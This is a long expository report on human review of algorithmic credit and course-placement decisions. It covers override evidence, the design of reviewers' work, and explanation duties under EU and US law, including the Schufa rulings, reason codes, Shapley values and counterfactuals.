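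The evidence on algorithm aversion is less direct. Chen and colleagues infer it from two of the features in the table, which are that the borrower has loans elsewhere or that the officer asks to see documents the AI has already processed. Loans elsewhere make a case complex, which presumably suits the AI. An officer who asks for bank statements may distrust the AI, but may also have noticed something odd in the interview. One officer told them that people with more than ten years' experience have better judgment than the model, so the attitude does exist at the company.

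These effects also depend partly on how Chen and colleagues estimated the AI's profit. When they assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount under the AI's limit unless it was too low, the results became much weaker. The three features related to personal ties, supervision and targets remained significant, but only two of the five kinds of soft information and one of the four signs of aversion or fatigue remained so. The harm from bad incentives is therefore better established than the benefit from any particular kind of soft information.

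Until 1 July 2024, the company paid its officers a fixed salary and a bonus, with no explicit weight on the quality of their loans. From that date, its evaluations gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's loans from the previous 12 months.

In the second half of the year, information about family support and business prospects added more to profit than it had in the first half, while home-province ties and remote areas no longer had a significant effect. Falling behind colleagues and both signs of algorithm aversion did more damage than before. Fatigue, which had made no significant difference before July, now reduced the officers' contribution. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who are accountable for defaults rely less on the AI and find the decisions more tiring.

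This comparison covers two halves of a year at one company, with no group of officers who stayed on the old terms. At about the same time, the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that looks for customers, which could by itself have reduced the pressure to approve bad applications. The change in pay may still have helped, but a lender that copies it should expect officers to trust their own judgment more, including in the complex cases where the AI is probably better.

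### Moving students up or down in New York

There is less evidence from education on whether staff are right to override. Dougherty and colleagues' 2014 paper on Wake County has no results on achievement, so it cannot show whether the pupils whom schools kept out of accelerated maths would have coped.

The New York trial comes closer, although an algorithm made the changes rather than a member of staff. The algorithm used school grades as well as the placement test, so it was rather like a reviewer with a fuller file. Bergman and colleagues found that placement test scores typically explained less than 1% of the variation in who passed college-level English and about 10% in maths. Adding school grades typically explained another 10% in both subjects. An adviser who reviews an English placement using only the test score therefore has almost no information about whether the student will pass.

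The old system left plenty of mistakes to correct. The Center for the Analysis of Postsecondary Readiness (CAPR), the research partnership behind the trial, used a model to estimate how often that system had put students in the wrong course at five of the colleges. Its estimates ranged from 32% to 50% in maths and from 43% to 52% in English. By the same estimates, most of these students had been ready for a higher course than they got.

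Most of the algorithm's changes moved students up to the college-level course. According to MDRC, these students were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to complete a college-level course with at least a C within three terms than they would have been under the old system. Those who moved down were 8 to 10 points less likely to do so. The students who moved up passed almost as often as those the old system placed in the course (60% against 63% in maths, and 65% against 67% in English).

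When a student's placement was in doubt, moving them up to a college-level course usually helped and moving them down to a remedial one usually hurt, even though the algorithm used better information than the placement test. Bergman and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of students would earn more credits by starting in remedial maths, and 6% by starting in remedial English. A college could reasonably let advisers move students up on their own authority but require a second opinion before moving anyone down. However, these results come from students the algorithm chose to move, and advisers might choose less well.

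The benefits were also limited. In maths, the algorithm's advantage in enrolment and passing had disappeared by the third term. In English, students placed by the algorithm were still 2.9 percentage points more likely to have passed the college-level course. MDRC found no effect on whether students stayed at college or earned a degree. Ganga reports in *The Evolution of Multiple Measures Placement at CAPR Study Colleges* that after the trial ended, non-experts at the colleges struggled to maintain and update the algorithms without the researchers' help.

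### Who gains and who loses

An override that is right for the lender can be expensive for the borrower. At LendingClub, two people with the same credit profile could pay different rates because the company had picked only one of them for review. If the reviewer had found a real risk, the higher rate at least reflected it. But a borrower who was going to repay anyway paid more because the reviewer was cautious, and could not have known that someone with the same profile got a better offer.

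The Chinese borrowers mostly gained, at least at first, because officers gave them larger and cheaper loans than the AI proposed, and many would otherwise have got no loan. Those who fell behind may have ended up worse off, since a company that recovers its money by contacting relatives can profit from a loan that the borrower regrets. Officers seem to have given particularly generous terms to people from their home province, an advantage that other applicants had no way to get.

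Given discretion, the suppliers shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Before they had the slider, more than half of their credit went to the safest group. Some customers with little public information about them probably gained because their supplier knew them well. Total lending did not grow, so other customers must have received less.

In New York, the choice of placement method affected groups of students differently. One college had data on how nearly all its students performed in college-level courses, because at least one of the two methods would have placed almost everyone in them. Bergman and colleagues could therefore compare students who were equally likely to pass. Under the test, Black students were 15 percentage points less likely than comparable white students to be placed in college-level maths, and 21 points less likely in English. Under the algorithm, the gap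 was about 6 points in maths and less than 1 point in English. Across all seven colleges, however, white students gained more college-level maths places from the algorithm than Black and Hispanic students did, so the overall gaps in maths placement grew even though the algorithm was fairer than the test.

The clearest evidence on how limiting overrides affects different groups comes from Wake County, where a rule gave people less room to depart from a score when placing pupils in maths classes. Before the rule, about 40% of low-income pupils who met the cut-off took accelerated maths, and by 2012–13 nearly 90% did. Among eligible Black and Hispanic pupils, the share rose from about 45% to about 90%.

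Dougherty and colleagues also compared pupils with the same predicted score at the same school. Among those who entered middle school in 2008–09, before the district adopted the rule, the share of middle-school years spent in accelerated maths was 10.5 percentage points lower for low-income pupils than for better-off pupils. Under the rule, this gap fell to 2 or 3 points. The gap between Black and Hispanic pupils and their white and Asian classmates fell from 7.4 points to 1 or 2 and was no longer statistically significant. The old system had depended more on recommendations and preferences, but the data cannot separate the teachers' part in poorer pupils' disadvantage from the parents'.

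Accelerated maths may not benefit every pupil who gets a place. The cut-off was low enough to include about three quarters of the district's pupils, and the accelerated classes had about five more pupils than the ordinary ones. Dougherty and colleagues cite earlier research by Clotfelter and others, who found that moving weaker pupils into algebra early harmed them. Teachers may therefore sometimes have been right to keep a pupil just above the cut-off out of the course.

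## Setting up the reviewer's work

The Chinese loan officers did best when they had information the AI lacked, and worst when personal ties or targets distorted their decisions. How an employer sets up the job affects both. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three things human oversight can achieve. In a handover, a person takes over where the system fails or reaches its limits, as German risk analysts do after a yellow light. Error detection means spotting wrong outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy, the most demanding, means the person and the system together do better than either alone. An analyst who takes over a case may not need the system's recommendation, but someone checking for errors has to see it. An organisation should therefore decide which job it wants done before it designs the reviewer's screen.

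### An exact score or a simple yes or no

A system can show the reviewer its exact score or a coarser version, such as "yes" or "no". *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested both on 149 American loan specialists, who had 12 years' experience on average. Each specialist judged 50 real loan applications, ten in each of five formats, and earned $0.10 for every correct decision. They saw eight facts about each application, including income, time in the job and three credit scores. In one format, they worked without AI. In another, they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the other three, they saw only whether this estimate was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70.

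| Who decided, and with what help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Specialist without AI | 68% |
| Specialist with the exact estimate | 70% |
| Specialist with yes or no, threshold 30 | 69% |
| Specialist with yes or no, threshold 50 | 74% |
| Specialist with yes or no, threshold 70 | 67% |
| AI alone | 82% |
| Nobody: approve every application | 66% |

Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that a threshold of 50% would work best, because a lender would use that threshold if it had only the AI's estimate. Suppose a lender gains *g* from approving a loan if the borrower repays and loses *l* if not. If the chance of repayment is *p*, the lender gains on average by approving when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *l*, or when *p* is above *l* / (*g* + *l*). The experiment rewarded correct approvals and correct refusals equally, so the threshold was 50%. With the ten-to-one costs used earlier,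 it would be about 91%.

This threshold is only approximately the best one, because moving it changes both the recommendation for applicants between the old and new thresholds and how often people follow recommendations. A "yes" at 70 is a stronger endorsement than a "yes" at 50. The approximation works well if a small move hardly affects how often people follow recommendations, and if the cases in which they follow them resemble the rest.

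Less information can help because the specialists gave their own reading of the file too much weight. A specialist who dislikes an application may refuse it despite an estimate of 60. In the yes-or-no format, that applicant gets the same "yes" as one with an estimate of 95, and the specialist is more likely to approve. With a threshold of 50, this format was also about 7% faster than showing the exact estimate, at 42.6 seconds per application.

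However, the AI had all the information the specialists had, and the specialists would have done even better by always following it. A reviewer who has just learned about a severance payment has information the system lacks, and may need to know whether the system's estimate was 48 or 5. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no benefit from coarser advice in their fact-checking experiment. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers confidence scores. A lender could show "yes" or "no" first and keep the exact score one click away, though neither source tests this combination.

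Management should set the threshold based on the consequences of errors instead of letting reviewers choose it. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the specialists for their preferred threshold, many chose one above 50. Only 69 of the 149 wanted the exact score, while 45 preferred a yes or no and 35 wanted no AI.

In some jobs the displayed score may matter little. In the admissions experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, two similarly accurate models gave different scores to 73% of 19,545 applicants, and officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Among these applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows for an increase of about one point, which is large relative to these applicants' admission rate of about 4%, so the result does not quite prove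 that the score had no influence.

### Deciding before or after the recommendation

A reviewer can commit to a decision before seeing the system's recommendation, or see the recommendation along with the file. Deciding first takes longer, and reviewers may then be reluctant to change their minds even when the system is right. But it also records their independent judgment. Always switching to the system's answer when it differs from their own suggests automation bias, while never switching suggests algorithm aversion.

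In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, loan evaluators made an initial decision alone, received the algorithm's recommendation and then made the final decision, according to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*. The final decisions were better than those of people alone or the algorithm alone, which is the synergy that Gaube and colleagues describe. But every evaluator decided before seeing the recommendation, so the experiment cannot show whether that order helped.

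Dreyfuss and Hoong showed specialists the application before the AI's output in 90% of cases and after it in 10%. They found no systematic effect on decisions from the order, or from asking for an estimate before the specialist had seen both. This is a fairly weak test of deciding first, because giving an estimate is less of a commitment than making a decision, and the specialists spent less than a minute on each case. Creating a record of independent judgment is therefore a better reason to have reviewers decide first than any proven gain in accuracy.

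A company can also hide the recommendation from the first reviewer. Lu's page summarises a field experiment with buyers at a Chinese environmental technology company. The buyers worked harder when only managers saw the AI's advice, but when the buyers saw it too, they made less effort and relied on it too much, and costs rose. A bank could adapt this by having an analyst decide unaided and sending a second person only the cases where the analyst and the system disagree. The bank would have to pay for the second review, and the findings from purchasing may not apply to lending.

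### Whether explanations help or merely persuade

*The Power of Disagreement* also varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that seeing the reasons did not substantially increase overrides but made them more accurate. Evaluators wrongly refused fewer good borrowers and did not approve significantly more borrowers who later defaulted. Lu gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

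The model's reasons were most useful when they seemed to contradict each other or the facts of the case. If a model recommends refusing a loan but lists a long record of punctual payments among its main factors, the reviewer has reason to look again. Evaluators who responded to such contradictions tended to override the model at the right time. Very frequent overrides, however, made decisions worse.

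Showing the reasons increased the benefit of working together when evaluators had a lot of information about the applicant, but reduced it when they had little. This is probably because evaluators with few facts have little to check a reason against, so they can only judge whether it sounds convincing.

Lu and Zhang found a similar pattern in a separate experiment with a large Asian microloan company. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports that people added nothing to the AI's decisions when they had only a large volume of information or only explanations, but reduced defaults when they had both. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), when evaluators had about 70 facts per applicant, the default rate was 10.6% for loans chosen by people alone, 5.2% for those chosen by the AI alone, and 3.1% for those chosen by people with the AI and its explanations. The article gives no approval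 rates, so the lower default rates could partly reflect more refusals. The extra facts included alcohol purchases and hospital visits, which many lenders could not or should not collect.

Explanations also reduced a gender bias in that experiment. The AI treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men, and evaluators who saw the explanations tended to correct for this.

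Explanations can also mislead. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied counsellors at a public employment service. They argue that an explanation can draw a counsellor's attention to the one feature that conflicts with their beliefs and away from other relevant features.

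A useful explanation therefore points to something the reviewer can check, as the assistant for the Los Angeles court did by quoting the case file. A reason such as "debts too high" is more useful beside the credit report that lists the debts. If reviewers override fewer decisions after a lender adds explanations but catch no more errors, the explanations are probably just persuading them to accept the decisions.

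### Information the system does not have

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions credit applications as an example of where the guidance applies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. A reviewer who can only reread the application form can hardly consider those factors.

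The main choice is whether reviewers may gather information as they see fit or must follow a rule. *Out of Balance?* describes a lender whose guidelines use the risk score to recommend either a video call or a face-to-face meeting. Such a rule saves time and makes treatment more consistent. But the score then influences how well the reviewer gets to know the applicant, which makes the review less independent of the system.

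Written statements from applicants are becoming harder to rely on. Lu's page reports an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The share written with AI help varied from none to 75%. When 15% to 30% of applicants used AI, more qualified borrowers got loans and defaults did not change. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded more alike, evaluators made less effort and became more reluctant to approve, and the loans they chose performed worse. A lender that adds a free-text box to its form should therefore let reviewers call applicants and ask for documents.

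### Time for each case

The right amount of time for a review depends on what the reviewer has to find out. Interviewing an applicant, as the Chinese officers did, takes far longer than reading eight facts on a screen. If each review takes half an hour, the 1,000 monthly reviews in the earlier lending example would take four people 125 hours each. If applications double with the same staff, reviewers have 15 minutes per review.

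A daily quota makes staffing predictable but encourages reviewers to accept the recommendation in difficult cases. A minimum time per case prevents instant confirmation, although a reviewer can wait for it to pass. An average time budget is probably better, because it lets reviewers spend five minutes on a missing payslip and an hour on a complicated business. Management can look for problems by checking whether reviews get shorter as the queue grows, or whether reviewers close files without opening the documents.

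### Authority to change the outcome

Reviewers need permission to override automated decisions, and managers who accept their overrides. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers also had too much work and no clear guidelines on when to override. England's exam regulator had an external advisory group when it standardised grades in 2020, but the group had no power to change how the regulator used its algorithm.

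A lender can require a second signature for overrides. This may stop favouritism and careless approvals, but it also makes agreeing with the system easier than disagreeing. The lender can avoid that by basing the requirement on the size of the loan, whether or not the reviewer agrees with the system. Some evidence suggests that giving staff the final say need not do harm. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025) found that it did not lower the quality of AI-based investment advice at a European savings bank. In a microlending experiment described on Lu's page, telling evaluators that they were the primary authority led them to process information more deeply and use the AI's advice more selectively, without making their decisions worse.

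Reviewers' authority to override the system works better with rules on when to use it, and the bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for such rules. A rule could require reviewers to consider an override when a document contradicts the data, when the form has no place for an important circumstance, or when the system's reasons contradict its recommendation.

Reviewers also need to understand the system. In its advice of October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) said that officials must know how the automated process works and how it shapes the decision. But in draft guidance quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, the AP warns organisations against making reviewers responsible for the whole system. A reviewer who notices the same wrong debt in five files should be able to report it to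 someone with the power to suspend automatic decisions.

### Recording reasons

An organization can use records to show a court that a review was real, which Uber could not do for its drivers. Choosing from a menu of standard reasons is quick and makes the reasons easy to count, but reviewers may habitually choose the first item. Free text takes longer but can capture facts that nobody anticipated. A short menu plus one sentence naming the decisive fact and its source gives most of the benefit of both.

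Reviewers should give reasons when they agree with the system as well as when they override it. If only overrides need a written justification, a tired reviewer can save time by agreeing. Identical sentences in many files are a warning sign, as are reasons that merely repeat the system's explanation. The AP's draft also suggests monitoring how often each reviewer rejects the algorithm's output, as "a starting point for further investigation".

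### How employers pay and judge reviewers

Reviewers can become less careful when their employer rewards speed. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, from 2016 to 2019, the welfare agency compared people's tax records with the income they had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Employees were supposed to review these notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets prioritised volume over accuracy.

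Judging loan reviewers only by defaults creates the opposite problem. Refusing is safer for them because they get blamed for approving bad loans but never for turning away good customers. In 2024, the Chinese lender studied by Chen and colleagues began judging reviewers on both the number and the quality of their loans, which also gives them a reason to approve good applicants. A lender can also have a second analyst decide a sample of refused applications without seeing the first decision. This gets some refusals checked, though the second analyst may also be wrong.

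Reviewers may find it harder to sustain their effort as systems improve. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a formal model to argue that a better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a person and a very good AI may together do worse than a person and a weaker AI. Seeded cases, which contain deliberately misleading data or outputs, give reviewers a reason to keep looking, and the AP's draft recommends them. An employer should judge reviewers on many cases together, because a reviewer who gets blamed for each override that turns out badly will soon stop overriding.

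### A specification for two reviewers

The specification below is for a bank analyst who reviews loans and a college officer who reviews course placements. There is much less research on placement officers, so much of their column is adapted from lending. The times are starting points to adjust after timing real cases. An official who reviews a school match has the narrower job of checking the facts that determine a child's priority before the program assigns places.

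| Part of the job | Loan reviewer | Placement officer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Applications in the review band, requests for review and random checks | Placements near the cut-off, students' requests and random checks |
| First look | Application, account history and documents, without the recommendation | School grades, test scores and time since leaving school, without the recommendation |
| First decision | Record "approve" or "refuse" | Record the course level |
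| Recommendation | See yes or no at a cut-off based on the costs of errors, with reasons beside the source documents; open the exact score if needed | See whether the predicted chance of passing is above the cut-off, with the data behind it; open the exact figure if needed |
| Extra information | Call the applicant and request documents | Talk to the student and request missing school records |
| Time | 30 minutes on average, with no daily quota | 15 minutes on average, before course enrolment closes |
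| Authority | Approve or refuse alone up to a set loan size; hand over applications from acquaintances | Move a student up alone; get a second opinion before moving one down |
| Suspected faults | Report them to a named manager who can suspend automatic decisions | Report them to a named manager who can suspend automatic placements |
| Reasons | Name the decisive fact and its source in every case | Name the decisive fact and its source in every case |
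| Evaluation | Seeded cases, second reviews of refusals and repayment across many loans | Seeded cases, second reviews of remedial placements and later course results |
| Warning signs | Reviewer always or never switches to the system's answer; reviews shorten as the queue grows; reasons repeat word for word | Officer always or never switches to the system's answer; hardly any student moves up; officer decides without opening school records |

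## Explaining a refusal or a placement

The letter to the applicant can start from the reason the reviewer recorded in the file, but it has to contain more. The applicant has never seen the file and needs to know which facts the lender or school used, how they led to the result, and what the applicant can dispute. In the EU, courts have worked out the details mainly in cases about credit bureaus.

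### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had treated her as unable to afford it. Yet the bureau showed CK a score that indicated very good credit, and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

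In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the bureau had broken the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The bureau sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she had already received enough. CK challenged this in the Vienna administrative court. A court-appointed expert thought she needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The administrative court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

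In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person who faces an automated decision can demand, under Article 15 of the GDPR, an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the system used. A complex formula or a description of every step does not meet this standard, because most people could not follow it. The organisation must explain the system even if it is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The bureau also had to explain why its two assessments of her differed.

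The Court reasoned that people cannot give their view of a decision, or contest it, without understanding the grounds for it. That suggests a test for a draft letter. Someone who did not work on the system should be able to read it and name a fact that, if wrong, would have changed the outcome.

The bureau had argued that further details were trade secrets. The Court held that an organisation making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that EU law rules out a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

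### An explanation only after a refusal

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice narrowed the group of people who can use this right. According to Pfitzer's *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the case concerned a man who had received a letter from Schufa with a table of every score it had supplied about him in the previous year. For enquiries by the same bank, Schufa's estimates of the chance that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why they differed.

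The court held that Schufa must explain how it calculated a score only if a business relied mainly on that score when it refused, carried out or ended a contract. The appeal court in Dresden had considered this irrelevant, so four cases are going back there, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also holds that the right to an explanation depends on an automated decision under Article 22.

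Applicants cannot see how a bank reaches its decision, so the German judges made it easier to prove that a score decided the matter. If Schufa sent a score and the business made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive, and Schufa has to rebut this. Schufa cannot do so merely by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves. A bank that does look at the whole file will need records of how it used the score, because Schufa may ask for them.

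The court also found that Schufa's table, which rated each type of data on a scale from "++" to "–", explained too little. Schufa would have to set out the criteria behind those ratings, how it weighs the types of data against each other, and the reason for obvious oddities such as the same bank's widely differing scores. But the GDPR gives no right to information about how scientifically sound the scoring model is.

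Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) welcomes the easier proof but objects that people can now look into the calculation only after it has led to the refusal of a loan or a flat. This is a real loss, although people can ask for the data a bureau holds about them at any time. They can find a wrong entry before they apply, but not how heavily it counts. The gap is also smaller for consumer loans, because Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive requires the lender to explain an assessment even if it is only partly automated. People refused a phone contract or a flat have no such alternative.

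Germany's new rule on scoring, section 37a of its data protection act, took effect on 20 November 2026. Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution of the country's data protection authorities, treats the section as an exception to the ban in Article 22. Organisations that use scores outside automated decisions should still consider the section's criteria when judging whether their scoring is lawful.

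### What Schufa had to tell OQ

In late 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden decided the case of OQ, whose complaint had led to the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that she applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, from a scorecard built for this one product, and the bank refused. OQ had no record of missed payments and had met her mortgage obligations.

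An 86% chance of repayment implies that about 14 borrowers in 100 would default. The bank labelled it "significantly increased to high risk", although it sounds good to most people. The court required Schufa to explain why this score counted as high risk, identify the data it had used, state whether information about her neighbourhood had played a part, rank the factors by their influence and describe how changes to them would have altered the score. Schufa could keep the formula, the exact coefficients and the make-up of its comparison groups secret. General information about scoring was not enough, according to a summary of the court's press release by IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce. The court let the Hessian data protection commissioner choose how to enforce these requirements, and it allowed an appeal.

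The Wiesbaden ruling is hard to reconcile with the later Federal Court of Justice ruling on one point. PPC Land reports that it also requires Schufa to explain why the data help to predict repayment, which comes close to the question of scientific soundness that the federal judges excluded. One plain sentence for each factor, such as "people who have recently applied for several loans default more often", would probably satisfy both courts if it is true of the model.

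Lenders face the same duty when they make the automated decision themselves. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose system had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. The company was fined because it did not give the customers adequate information when they asked for the reasons. The fine would have been larger if the company had not cooperated.

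### Schufa's new score

Schufa replaced its old scoring method on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The old scores drew on more than 250 possible factors. The new method has twelve criteria, each with a published number of points, so consumers can add up their own score, and it is easier to check than most models used on this scale.

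vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations, describes complaints that still reached its advice centres between March and May. A man with more than €300,000 in the bank and no debts scored 695 and felt wronged. Others lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider, and one asked what his flat had to do with his finances. He could not learn that from a published table of points, which shows how many points people lose for a new address but not why Schufa thinks the address matters.

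Another man wanted Schufa to correct how long he had lived at his address. Schufa asked for an official certificate that he would have had to pay for, and did not tell him where the wrong data came from. vzbv chose especially striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are, but they suggest that a lender's letter should give the source of each important fact as well as its effect on the score.

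### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision about them is based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

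The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds little when a computer refuses a loan by itself. It adds more in education. If a teacher genuinely made a decision, it falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but a pupil could still ask what a model contributed to it.

It is unclear when this right begins. The amended Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable, defers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, so nobody can use the right yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", that the list already exists, and that legislators could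 have named Article 86 if they had wanted to defer it.

The lender's argument seems slightly stronger, because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed, but relying on that argument would be unwise. An organisation that can already explain its decisions under the GDPR needs to add little more than a sentence on what the system and the human reviewer each did.

### Notices in the United States

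American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The official commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

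Most lenders use reason codes, standard phrases linked to the factors in a scorecard. A code can be as brief as "length of credit history", since the commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. A German bureau that gave only this explanation would be repeating Schufa's mistake. Under a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used and tell the applicant how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

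Under the commentary, if an application falls into a "gray band" for review and a person then refuses it, the reasons given must come from both the score and the person's assessment. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a person refused the loan anyway, the reasons must come from the person's assessment. A lender whose software prints reason codes from the score alone will therefore send inaccurate notices to some applicants whose files an analyst reviewed.

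The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender cannot justify a vague notice by saying its model is too complicated to explain. In 2023 it warned lenders against simply picking the closest reason on the sample form. If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of their profession, for example, the lender cannot give "insufficient income" as the reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should first check whether it still stands. Lenders must give specific and accurate reasons regardless, because the law and the regulation require it.

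### How the comparison changes the main reason

Even with a simple scorecard, the main reason for a refusal depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 200 points, and one applicant scores 175.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Maximum | Points below maximum | Average of those who just passed | Points below that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
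| Credit use | 25 | 70 | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Length of history | 40 | 60 | 20 | 58 | 18 |
| Recent enquiries | 30 | 40 | 10 | 32 | 2 |
| Payment record | 80 | 80 | 0 | 78 | −2 |
| Total | 175 | 250 | 75 | 203 | 28 |

Credit use is the share of their available credit that the applicant has already borrowed. It is the first reason for the refusal when the applicant's points are compared with the maximum, with 45 points lost, but length of credit history comes first when they are compared with the points of applicants who just passed.

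Comparing the applicant's points with the maximum is misleading because it favours whichever factor has the most points available. Applicants who just passed averaged only 35 of the 70 points for credit use, so a low score on that factor did not stop them from getting a loan. Nearly all of them had a long credit history, which this applicant lacked.

The commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare the applicant with those who scored at or slightly above the cut-off or with the average of all applicants, or to use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The two comparisons can also rank the factors differently. If all applicants average 45, 50, 31 and 74 points on the four factors, this applicant is 20 points below average on credit use and 10 below on length of history, so credit use comes first again.

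An American notice would probably include both factors under either method. Their order matters more under the Wiesbaden ruling, which requires a ranking. A lender should choose one method in advance and use it for everybody, so that it can't pick the less embarrassing reason in each case. Comparing the applicant with people who just passed seems better for a refusal, because the applicant wants to know why others got the loan.

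### Shapley values

In a scorecard, each factor adds its own points, and anyone can see how many. In most machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Shapley values are a common way to divide such a model's score among its factors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game.

The calculation begins with the average score of a reference group. It then replaces the group's values with the applicant's, one factor at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. The result depends on the order of the steps, so the method averages over all possible orders. For factor *i* out of *n*, the Shapley value is

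φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other factors, including the empty set, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have those of the reference group. The values for all the factors add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the group's average.

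The method gives −10, −18, −2 and +2 for the scorecard above when the reference group is the applicants who just passed. These are the differences in the last column of the table with the signs reversed. Lenders who use Shapley values therefore still have to choose a comparison. Software often uses a sample of all past customers by default, and a lender may adopt that without noticing that it is a choice.

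Shapley values can also mislead applicants about what would raise their score. Suppose one model deducts 60 points from anyone who has both high credit use and a short history, while another deducts 60 from anyone who has either. If an applicant has both and the reference group has neither, each factor gets a Shapley value of −30 in both models. But reducing their credit use would get the applicant all 60 points back under the first model and none under the second.

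Correlated factors are also a problem. If the method varies each factor separately, the model may have to score people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 15-year credit history. Another version of the method accounts for these correlations, but it can assign influence to a factor the model never uses, merely because that factor is correlated with one the model does use. That would be a serious fault in an American notice, where the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored.

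### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested this kind of explanation for CK.

The applicant had 175 points and needed 25 more. Raising the score for credit use from 25 points to 50 would have been enough. A short credit history best explains why this applicant failed when similar people passed, but a longer one would not have been enough by itself, because even the full 60 points for history would have brought the total only to 195. Both the explanation and the change that would have been enough are worth telling the applicant, who may want to dispute the refusal now and apply again next year.

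There is usually more than one counterfactual, and the lender chooses which to send. Full marks for history and enquiries together would also have brought this applicant to 205 points, but building a longer history takes years. If a model uses the applicant's postcode, the lender could recommend paying off a credit card without mentioning that the same person would have been approved if they lived in another street. A lender should therefore send a counterfactual and also list the main factors, including those the applicant cannot change.

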